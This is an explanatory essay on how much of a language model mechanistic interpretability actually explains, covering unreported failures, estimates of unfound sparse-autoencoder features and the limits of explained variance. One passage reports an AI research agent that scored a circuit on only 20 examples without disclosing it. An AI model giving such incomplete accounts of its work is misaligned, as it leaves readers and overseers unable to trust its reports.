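Even these corrections are valid only if every reported success is real. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 favourable articles used a weak baseline, such as a standard solver running at needlessly high accuracy. When they repeated ten of the comparisons against stronger baselines, the standard method performed better in seven. In the invented example, if a quarter of the reported successes would fail a stricter test, the success rate falls from 53% to 40%.

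### Is there a count for interpretability?

Nobody appears to have made a file-drawer calculation for interpretability. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, say that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, but they give no rate for interpretability. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, say that the field's negative results and replications are scattered across blog posts, Discord servers, social media threads and private messages. They propose a shared platform to collect them, and recommend that researchers test their methods on random or complete slices of data and report the cases that fail.

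Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none contained a test that could have falsified its causal claim, although three had a partial sensitivity analysis. They chose the papers deliberately and say that the sample can't show how common the problem is. Their audit is the closest thing to a census of unreported failures, but it covers only what papers disclose. Even a perfect version would miss whatever researchers tried and didn't report, including projects that never became papers.

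Selection can also happen inside a single experiment. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates interpretability research by rerunning its code. In one case, an AI research agent had scored a circuit on only the first 20 examples and did not report this. The circuit happened to score better on the full dataset, but readers of the agent's report could not have known that.

Interpretability researchers share some failures informally, so the field may be more open than its papers suggest. In April 2024 Google DeepMind published a collection of early results, replications and negative results that didn't yet meet the team's bar for a paper. More systematic evidence may come from groups such as Second Look Research, which has run a summer fellowship for replicating AI safety research. But replication can only show how many published successes hold up. Counting the unreported failures would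 require a record of abandoned projects.

### Satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts

One prominent paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), did disclose its success rate. It presents case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. For each prompt, the researchers built an attribution graph, a diagram of how features in a replacement model influence one another on the way to an answer. How closely these graphs match the original model is a separate question, with its own scores. The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and they called the cases they highlighted "undoubtedly a biased sample".

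Without that admission, a reader would have seen only successes. If the true success rate were 25%, successes would have to be 27 times as likely to be reported as failures to produce the hypothetical literature of 36 successes and 4 failures. That ratio is within the range suggested by other fields.

The quarter is still a rough figure. Lindsey and colleagues say it is difficult to quantify precisely, and "satisfying" was their own judgement. They also chose the prompts themselves rather than taking a random sample of what people ask Claude. Researchers tend to pick short prompts that seem likely to have an interesting answer, so I would guess the rate for ordinary use was lower.

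Even when the method produces a satisfying account, it captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Suppose a satisfying graph explained a fifth of what happened on its prompt and an unsatisfying one explained nothing. With satisfying graphs for a quarter of prompts, average coverage would be 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%. The one-fifth figure is hypothetical, but the calculation shows why success on a quarter of prompts doesn't mean that researchers understood a quarter of the model.

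Lindsey and colleagues similarly disclosed that they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They said the replacement model may have missed some of the features, or Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan. In the best-known example, Haiku had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the new line, which suggests that it was planning the rhyme.

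These reasons have different implications for coverage. If researchers examined 20 poems and found planning in ten, they might have detected it in every poem where it occurred, or in only half of them. A record of failed attempts would therefore be more useful if it separated failures of the method from cases where there was nothing to find, though often nobody will know which occurred.

### Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs

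Also in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a detailed account of a failure. To find out whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, they trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They then tested the probes on unfamiliar data, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests) that were not in the training data.

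Ordinary linear probes, which read a layer's activations directly, were nearly perfect. A probe that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, a probe did well on prompts like those in its training data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it read the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the SAE had lost information relevant to harmful intent.

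The team's one success was that SAE probes helped it notice accidental differences between its harmful and harmless prompts, such as formatting, though it thought it could probably have found these without SAEs. It gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of its own results and negative findings elsewhere. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) describe this as deprioritising mechanistic interpretability. That overstates the change, since the team planned to continue other interpretability work and keep SAEs as one of its tools.

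Some negative results do get through peer review. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) was published at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. SAEs had at first looked promising for finding accidental patterns in data and spotting poor datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier write-up, so anyone who had counted that write-up as a success would have had to revise the count.

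Smith and colleagues, by contrast, had decided that their material wasn't a good fit for a paper, so a survey limited to papers would have missed one of the most influential negative results in the field. Their SAE probes did no better on a task than a method that uses less compute. That is different from failing to explain a behaviour, and a success rate that mixed the two would be hard to interpret.

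Greater openness about failures could also mislead anyone whose selection model assumes the old reporting rate. In the invented example of 45 successes and 40 failures, if researchers start reporting failures with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1, the literature will contain 16 failures instead of 4. Someone who still assumes a probability of 0.1 will infer that there were 160 failures and that the success rate is 22%, although it remains 53%. A wave of negative results may therefore mean that interpretability is working less well, or only that researchers are reporting more of their failures.

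### Do existence proofs need a denominator?

A natural reply is that case studies were never meant to estimate a success rate. Lindsey and colleagues call theirs "existence proofs", meaning concrete evidence that particular mechanisms operate in particular contexts. One good example of a model planning ahead in a poem refutes the claim that language models never plan ahead, however many other poems the researchers looked at. Lindsey and colleagues also argue that the best measure of a method's value, as with a microscope, is the discoveries it makes possible.

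I think this reply is right about what one genuine case can establish, but the number of attempts affects how likely a case is to be genuine. Suppose that a false account has a 2% chance of passing a researcher's checks. If the researcher tries one prompt and the account passes, that is fairly good evidence. But if the researcher tries 100 prompts and every account is false, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If each false account had only a 0.01% chance of passing, that figure would be about 1%. An existence proof can therefore leave out the number of attempts only if its checks are strict enough that a false account would be unlikely to pass in that many tries.

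Checks in interpretability research are not always that strict. Méloux and colleagues include causal analyses among the methods that can "explain" a random network. Lin and Liu describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which changing activations along the direction thought to represent a feature had the expected effect on behaviour, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. The effect therefore didn't show that the researchers had found the right direction.

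The rhyming case is stronger evidence. When the researchers suppressed the model's preferred "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Steering towards another planned word worked only at the line break, where the plan appeared in the graph. The researchers fixed their labels and groupings of features before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they could not adjust their explanation to fit the results. A false explanation would be very unlikely to predict all of this, so the case is good evidence of planning even though we don't know how many poems they tried before it.

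Independent replications also support the existence claims, with reservations. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that the tracing method found interesting structure semi-autonomously, but with hints that different interpreter models may break a mechanism down differently. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's main SAE results using open SAEs for Llama 3.1. They extracted features and used them to steer the model, but concluded that major caution was needed.

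Even so, existence proofs show only that the explained share is above zero, which is compatible with 1% or 90%. A reader overgeneralizes by turning "the model planned this rhyme" into "the model plans its rhymes", and then into "we know how the model writes poetry". Lindsey and colleagues avoid this by saying that they suspect similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples but can't guarantee it.

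Measuring the success rate properly might not take very long. By their account, when tracing works, a trained researcher usually understands the overall picture of a graph within one or two hours. A team could draw 100 prompts at random from real use, decide in advance what would count as a satisfactory explanation, and publish the number of successes, so that nobody would have to guess how many failures went unreported. This would take perhaps 100 to 200 hours, or more if failed attempts took longer. If 25 of the 100 succeeded, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 8.5 percentage points.

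## Estimating the features that have not been found

Researchers know which behaviours they have failed to explain, but they don't know which features no SAE has found, so they have to use indirect evidence to estimate how many are missing. The best-known estimate starts from information that a model evidently contains but for which nobody has found a latent.

### Coffee shops and London boroughs

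In July 2024 Chris Olah of Anthropic argued that the missing features probably far outnumber the known ones. An SAE trained on one of the company's models had found 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and where its streets cross. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or 1.3 billion. Most would rarely be active, because few texts mention any particular coffee shop. There could also be many features for memorised passages, each active on hardly any text.

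Olah called these rare features a possible "dark matter" of interpretability. Other researchers use the phrase for the variance that an SAE fails to explain. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) cites both uses. Unexplained variance may not reflect how many rare features are missing, because rare features add almost nothing to the variance, and an SAE that reconstructs common features badly can leave a lot of it unexplained.

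Olah was probably referring to the largest of three SAEs that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. It had about 34 million latents, but about 65% of them never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live ones. To see whether a concept had a latent, the researchers gave the model a short prompt that ended with the concept and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote a label for each, and a person judged whether any label picked out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

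Templeton and colleagues also compared concepts of different frequencies, using 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. In each of the three SAEs, the chance of finding a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest SAE, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, finding a latent for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents. The researchers thought it quite likely that they had found only a small fraction of the features, short of the total by orders of magnitude, and that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training the model itself.

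Michaud and colleagues offer a simple explanation for the link with frequency. Suppose that each latent can represent one feature, and that the SAE's total penalty grows by the same amount every time a feature it can't represent occurs. An SAE with N latents then minimizes the penalty by representing the N most common features, so it will learn those and miss the rest.

The model may not have a separate feature for every coffee shop. Templeton and colleagues note that a model could refer to New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. It might identify a coffee shop in the same way, from features for coffee, a street and a name. Their test could also miss latents that exist, since a borough's latent would count as absent if it ranked sixth or fired on an earlier token. Olah's extrapolation from San Francisco to the whole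 dictionary assumes that other subjects have a similar ratio of unfound to found features, which seems unlikely for punctuation or grammar. The factor of a hundred is therefore a guess, although there is good evidence that this SAE was incomplete.

### What larger and newer dictionaries have found

Both arguments concern one layer of a model released in March 2024. Later work supports the general idea that larger dictionaries find more features, but also suggests that counting the extra latents is a poor way to estimate how many more.

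In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some latents reduced the error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others increased it because the smaller SAE already had the same information in another form, so adding them counted it twice. A larger SAE therefore contains some new features and some new ways of dividing up features the smaller one already had.

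In the worst case, nearly all the extra latents could represent no new features. Some features may vary continuously, as the time of day does, and an SAE can reduce its error slightly by using many latents for such a feature, each covering a small part of its range. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents in which one common feature was of this kind. That feature took up so many latents that the SAE discovered only 3 million features. They could not determine whether real SAEs have this problem, and some of the artificial features they tested didn't cause it.

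Some newer dictionaries are designed to find broader features rather than rarer ones. In June 2026 Anthropic described SAEs that take as input the average of all the activations in one turn of a conversation. If an ordinary SAE has 100 active latents per token, a 1,000-token reply produces 100,000 latent activations to read, while the averaged version produces 100. When a language model judged which latents described a turn more completely, it preferred the averaged ones 77% of the time. Picking the right turn out of ten was 74% accurate with the averaged latents and 95% accurate with the ordinary ones, which often recorded specific phrases. Researchers who want to know what a conversation was about may not need features that specific.

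Theory also leaves the total number of features unknown, because it only estimates a network's capacity, which the network may not fully use. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features a layer can store and read back grows exponentially with its number of neurons, as long as few features are active at once. A network that also has to compute with its features may have much less room. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) puts that limit at around d² features for a layer with d dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could then compute with about 17 million features, and reaching 1.3 billion would take about 36,000 dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, accordingly distinguishes how many features a model can represent, how many it can read at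 the same time, and how many it can compute.

### How to estimate unseen species

Ecologists use the insects they trap in a forest to estimate how many species live there. There are probably many uncaught species if many of those in the traps have turned up only once, and few if nearly every one has turned up dozens of times.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good made this idea precise at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) recounts. Let n be the number of individuals in the sample, and f₁ the number of kinds that appear exactly once. Their estimate is:

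probability that the next individual belongs to a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

We can see why by treating each individual in turn as a new arrival. Exactly f₁ of the n individuals belong to a kind that appears nowhere else in the sample, so about f₁/n of new arrivals should belong to kinds not yet seen.

The statistician Anne Chao's estimator gives the number of unseen kinds, using f₂ for the number that appear exactly twice:

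number of unseen kinds ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If all kinds were equally common, the ratio 2f₂/f₁ would estimate how many times the average kind appears in a sample of this size, and dividing f₁ by that ratio would give the number of unseen kinds. Real kinds differ in how common they are, which raises the true number, so the formula gives a minimum. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to music, concludes that any estimate of the share already seen is therefore a maximum.

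Suppose a researcher could draw 1,000 occurrences of features at random from a network and identify each one. The sample contains 240 different features, of which 120 appear once and 40 appear twice. The unseen features account for about 120/1,000, or 12%, of all occurrences, and there are at least 120²/(2 × 40), or 180, of them. The 240 features in the sample therefore account for about 88% of occurrences but at most 240/420, or 57%, of the network's features.

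The number of undiscovered features could be far higher than 180, which is only the minimum. The same 12% could be spread over 180,000 features or 180 million, and we could not distinguish these cases from a sample of 1,000.

Olah's figures give a more extreme example. If there are 1.3 billion features, and the nth most common occurs 1/n as often as the most common, then an SAE that has found the top 13 million has 1% of the features but 79% of their occurrences. Michaud and colleagues assumed in their simulation that frequency falls faster, so that the hundredth feature is 1,000 times rarer than the first. The same 1% of features would then account for about 99.98% of occurrences. This gap between the share of features and the share of occurrences is like the one Bushnaq described between an SAE's share of the features and its effect on the loss.

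### Are features like species?

Researchers have used these estimators on what language models write. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), for instance, estimates how much more a model would produce if people asked it more questions. Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for the features inside a network.

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) describes the standard problem, which assumes independent random draws from a fixed collection of distinct kinds. Features don't fit this perfectly, because a single token can have hundreds of them at once. This is fairly easy to handle, since *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) shows that an estimator of the same form works when each observation has several features. If 120 features each appear on exactly one of 1,000 sampled tokens, the next token should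 have about 0.12 new features on average. Taking only one token from each document would help to keep the draws independent.

Getting a sample that could contain the missing features is much harder. Suppose a researcher runs an SAE on a billion tokens and counts how often each latent fires. Even one that fires only once in 12 million tokens will fire about 83 times, so hardly any will fire just once or twice. Good–Turing will therefore put the unseen share near zero, but this estimate covers only features that have latents. The coffee shops will still be missing, because no latent responds to them.

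A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million, so some of the latents that Templeton and colleagues classed as dead may just fire rarely. The estimators could give a minimum for how many, using the number of latents that fired exactly once and the number that fired exactly twice.

Even with a better sample, it isn't clear what should count as one species. A single latent for San Francisco in Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this splitting, and it raises the count even if the network represents the city in the same way. Latents can also combine features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape. Training favours nine latents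 in a larger SAE, one for each combination, such as blue squares, because only one then has to be active per object. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the count would go from 200 to 10,000. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the latents of a first, and it broke down a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Absorption also distorts the frequencies. In an example from Chanin and colleagues (2024), an SAE has a latent for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". The general latent may not activate on "lion" because the specific one activates instead. Activation counts would then underestimate how common the general feature is, and both formulas depend on knowing which features are rare.

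### Different training runs, different latents

One way around the field-guide problem would be to train several SAEs on the same activations and treat each as a separate trap. Latents that appear in only one run would then count as species caught once.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, collected the kind of data such an estimate needs. They trained nine SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160m, each with 32,768 latents, and changed only the random starting weights. They counted two latents as the same if they pointed in nearly the same direction. Two of the SAEs shared only 42% of their latents, and about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Many of the unshared latents had good labels, so they weren't simply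 noise.

By the Good–Turing estimate from the nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a tenth run should be new. About 103,000 latents already appear in only one run, over three times as many as any one of the SAEs can hold. The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. If the share does level off there, every further run will add thousands more latents, and the estimated number of features will grow without limit. A finite network is unlikely to have an unlimited number of features, so many of these latents are probably different descriptions of the same thing.

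*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found evidence for this in 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in 5% or fewer. The unstable latents pointed in different directions each time, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. This is possible because different sets of directions can span the same space.

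The researchers used an artificial dataset of 100 known features to check that this could happen. SAEs recovered 80 of them almost every time. The other 20 lay in one plane, and the latents that SAEs learned there reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The result doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model has the same cause.

Perhaps researchers should count only the stable latents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a reason to expect a stable core. A person limited to a small vocabulary would keep the existing words they found most useful, and would still keep them if allowed more. SAEs should likewise learn the most prevalent features first and retain them as they grow. In the theory, the total number of such features is unknown and probably very large. Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than labels do. When Gerasimov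 and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed.

However, the stable share depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE. In the same study, an older type of SAE had 81% stable latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the stable share was about 64% with 64 active latents per token, 56% with 128 and close to zero with 256. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses a stricter test on image models, which a latent passes only if ablating its match in another SAE has the same effect. In three settings, 50, 211 and 368 of 640 sampled latents passed in all four other SAEs.

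A count of stable latents would also tend to leave out the rare features Olah was worried about. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones on average, and Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fired least were the ones no other run shared.

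## Explained variance and what it misses

Explained variance measures how closely an SAE's reconstruction matches a layer's true activations. It gives a single percentage for any layer of any model, and researchers don't have to decide what counts as one feature. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, name it as one of the two main measures researchers use to judge SAEs. Its weakness as a measure of understanding is that it gives the most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what the network relies on.

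### From squared errors to a percentage

Researchers square an SAE's reconstruction error on each input and average over many inputs. The result means little by itself, because it depends on how large the model's activations happen to be. They therefore compare it with the error of someone who knows nothing about the input and guesses the same vector c every time:

E‖x − c‖² = E‖x − x̄‖² + ‖x̄ − c‖²

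Here x is the true activation vector and x̄ is its average. The last term is zero only when c equals x̄, so the average is the best constant guess. Its error is the total variance of the activations, and dividing the SAE's error by this variance gives the FVU.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and four equally common inputs produce the activations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The average is (0, 0), and every vector has a squared length of 9 + 1, so the total variance is 10. A reconstruction that gets the first neuron exactly right and always guesses 0 for the second has a squared error of 1 on every input. Its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 1/10, so it explains 90% of the variance. A reconstruction that gets the second neuron exactly right and always guesses 0 for the first explains only 10%.

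Now suppose that the second neuron determines whether the network answers "John" or "Luke", while the first has no effect on the answer. Then the answer can be recovered from the reconstruction that explains 10% of the variance, but not from the one that explains 90%.

Squared errors in perpendicular directions add up, so the FVU of the whole layer is a weighted average of the FVUs in each direction:

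FVU = w₁ × FVU₁ + w₂ × FVU₂

Each direction's weight is its share of the total variance. In the example, this gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, or 10% again.

### When one direction has nearly all the variance

Delisle and Tan measured ten language models and found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. The cause is "massive activations", unusually large values in a few dimensions and mostly on a few tokens. Early layers produce these values, which make attention heads attend more to those tokens. The values can be nearly the same whatever the text is about.

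An SAE can get an excellent score just by rebuilding this one direction almost perfectly. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. By the weighted average above, the overall FVU understates the error in those other directions by a factor of about 1/(1 − w₁), or roughly 890 for this model. In GPT-2, an SAE can explain 99.6% of the total variance and still leave about 14% of the variance in the other directions unexplained.

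This problem affects some published scores less than others. In Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, the FVU outside the dominant direction was only about 2.1 times the overall FVU. Some other public SAEs use normalised activations, which substantially reduces the effect.

The dominant direction may also cause some of the differences between training runs. An SAE can build one large direction from many combinations of latents, and the combination differs from run to run. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. When they subtracted the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 reappeared. The same change reduced the error in the other directions by 34% for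 Qwen, but by less than 5% for the other models they tested.

### The error floor

If unexplained variance came only from features that the SAE was too small to include, a large enough SAE would remove it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) tested how the error changes with size, using SAEs with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. These SAEs keep only the k most active latents on each token and set the others to zero.

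The error followed a power law, falling by the same proportion with each doubling of the dictionary. But the curve fitted the data much better with an added constant, representing error that no increase in size would remove. With k = 32, the fitted formula gives an FVU of about 42% for 131,000 latents and 30% for 16 million, with a minimum of 20% however large the dictionary becomes. Raising k to 128 lowers this minimum only to about 18%.

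Gao and colleagues were not sure at first that there should be a floor. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise, which would be much harder for an SAE to reconstruct from a few latents.

### What the error consists of

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) looked for patterns in the error itself. They used 329 existing SAEs for three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they collected about 247,000 activations and computed the difference between each one and its reconstruction. They fitted predictors of this error on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the rest.

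They first tested whether a linear probe, here a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector, could predict the squared length of the error on each token. It explained between 70% and 95% of the variation, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. Token identity was a much worse predictor except in the earliest layers, so the task wasn't trivial.

We would expect this if the error consisted largely of features the SAE hadn't learned. Suppose the SAE has missed two features at right angles to each other, one with strength 2 whenever it is present and the other with strength 3. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the error is 4 when only the weaker feature is present, 9 when only the stronger one is, and 13 when both are. A weighted sum can reproduce all three values by adding 4 for the weaker feature and 9 for the stronger.

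Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the error vector, including its direction, by multiplying the activation by a matrix. This explained between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the SAE. The share was lower for SAEs with more latents or more active latents per token. The result suggests that SAEs largely fail to learn some regions of activation space. Reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the originals, but that alone doesn't explain the predictable error. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1 rather than the observed value of about 0.5.

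They called the part that the matrix could predict linear error and the rest nonlinear error. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted a curve to SAEs with W latents, of which about 60 were active on each token:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

Nonlinear error stayed at about 0.122 throughout. The part of the linear error that shrinks as the SAE grows is, on their account, made up of absent features, meaning those that a larger SAE would learn. Applying the curve to several sizes gives the following breakdown, as percentages of the total variance:

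| Latents | Absent features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| 131,072 | 6.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 25.1% |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 18.6% |

Individual tokens showed the same pattern as the averages. Small and large SAEs tended to reconstruct the same tokens badly, and the nonlinear error on each token stayed mostly constant as the SAE grew.

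Engels and colleagues tentatively explain the two parts of the error that don't shrink. The linear part could come from dense structure, which is present on most tokens and can't be broken down into a few features at a time. The SAE itself could introduce most of the nonlinear part. For instance, a latent for biblical text might activate at strength 4 when the true feature has strength 5, or activate slightly on passages about passwords.

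They checked this on artificial activations made from an SAE's own output, to which they added known amounts of each kind of error. Their estimates correlated with the added amounts at 0.98 for dense structure and 0.90 for introduced error. However, the method failed on activations made from random vectors. It therefore works only if real features are arranged somewhat like an SAE's latents, and nobody knows for certain whether they are.

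Other tests moderately support the distinction. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, while one trained on the linear error left 54%. The first SAE's latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from the errors of a single SAE. Engels and colleagues also tried a slower, more careful way of choosing which latents to activate. It reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor choice of latents probably isn't the main source of nonlinear error.

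### Will larger SAEs close the gap?

According to the fitted curve, halving the absent features takes about nine times as many latents. Going from a million latents to an unlimited number would remove only 3.3 of the 21.9 percentage points still unexplained. If the curve is right, making the same kind of SAE bigger is a poor way to explain the remaining variance in this layer.

The curve could be wrong because it extrapolates from SAEs with at most about a million latents. The nonlinear part stayed flat as the SAEs grew in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, but it fell somewhat in the other layers they checked, where they had fewer SAEs. It also fell when more latents were active on each token, so part of the floor comes from requiring explanations to use few latents at a time.

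A floor on SAE error doesn't mean that the network contains something people can't understand. If the nonlinear error comes from the SAE rather than the network, a different method might not produce it. Dense structure could also be simple, such as a record of the current token's position in the text.

The linear error also remains unexplained even though a matrix can predict it, because nobody has interpreted the matrix's millions of entries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* therefore distinguishes the predictability of the error from the existence of a floor.

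*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives another reason why a feature might stay in the error, based on a theoretical result about SAEs that are penalized for every active latent.

Learning a feature does not lower the training loss if representing it would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error, however large the dictionary is. Whether the penalty outweighs the reduction in error depends on the text. SAEs of several sizes trained on web pages violated the theory's condition when the researchers ran them on computer code, which suggests that their errors on code contained patterns worth learning.

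### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Even an FVU of zero wouldn't prove that an SAE had found the network's features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE could reconstruct every activation with a single active latent, by having a latent for every possible vector. Its FVU would be zero, but we would learn nothing from it about how the activations are organised.

Finite SAEs can have a milder version of the same problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features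 and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

The type of SAE made an even bigger difference when all the features were equally common. One type recovered only three of the 3,200 features, even though it explained about 67% of the variance, while another recovered 99.9% of them. A fairly high explained variance therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found most of the features.

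Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B, but forced each dictionary entry to stay close to a random starting direction. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs. An SAE can therefore achieve most of the score with limited freedom to find the right directions, although each entry could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for a good deal of learning.

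Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a more extreme case in another artificial test. In 200 training runs, SAEs rebuilt the activations almost perfectly but never recovered the full set of true features. They used roughly ten times as many active latents as there were active features, so they were combining many latents that didn't match the true features.

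### Do SAE errors do more harm than random ones?

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee reported evidence that the variance SAEs leave unexplained in GPT-2 affects the model's predictions more than random noise would. Gurnee replaced the model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, then did the same with random points at an equal distance from the true activations. The reconstructions changed the predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. This suggested that SAEs were making systematic errors in directions that matter for the model's output.

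The comparison may have been unfair to SAEs. Suppose that a model's activations vary in only 100 of 1,000 dimensions, and that the other 900 have no effect on its output. On average, a random error will have only a tenth of its squared length in the dimensions that matter. An SAE is trained on real activations, so its errors will fall mostly within those 100 dimensions and do more damage than random errors of the same size.

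Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with more realistic random errors. They took the difference between two real activations, or between two artificial ones with the same pattern of variation, and scaled it to the size of the SAE's error. These errors changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's did. The match was clearest in layer 6, and they did not explain why it was looser in some other layers.

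Their result counters the claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but the errors still disturb the model about as much as a typical difference of the same size between activations. Engels and colleagues similarly found that the linear and nonlinear errors each damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. On average, unexplained variance does seem to matter about as much as its size would suggest, though individual features within it can matter far more.

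### An easy feature and a hard one

A network whose task is completely known helps show how much a feature's importance can differ from the variance it explains. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two properties of a 32-bit input. The easy property is whether one particular bit is 1. The hard one is parity, which here means whether the number of 1s among four other bits is odd. The remaining 27 bits are irrelevant.

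The network learned to answer both questions perfectly on inputs it hadn't seen in training. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last layer before the output each feature explained. Both features have the same role there, since each determines one yes-or-no answer. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

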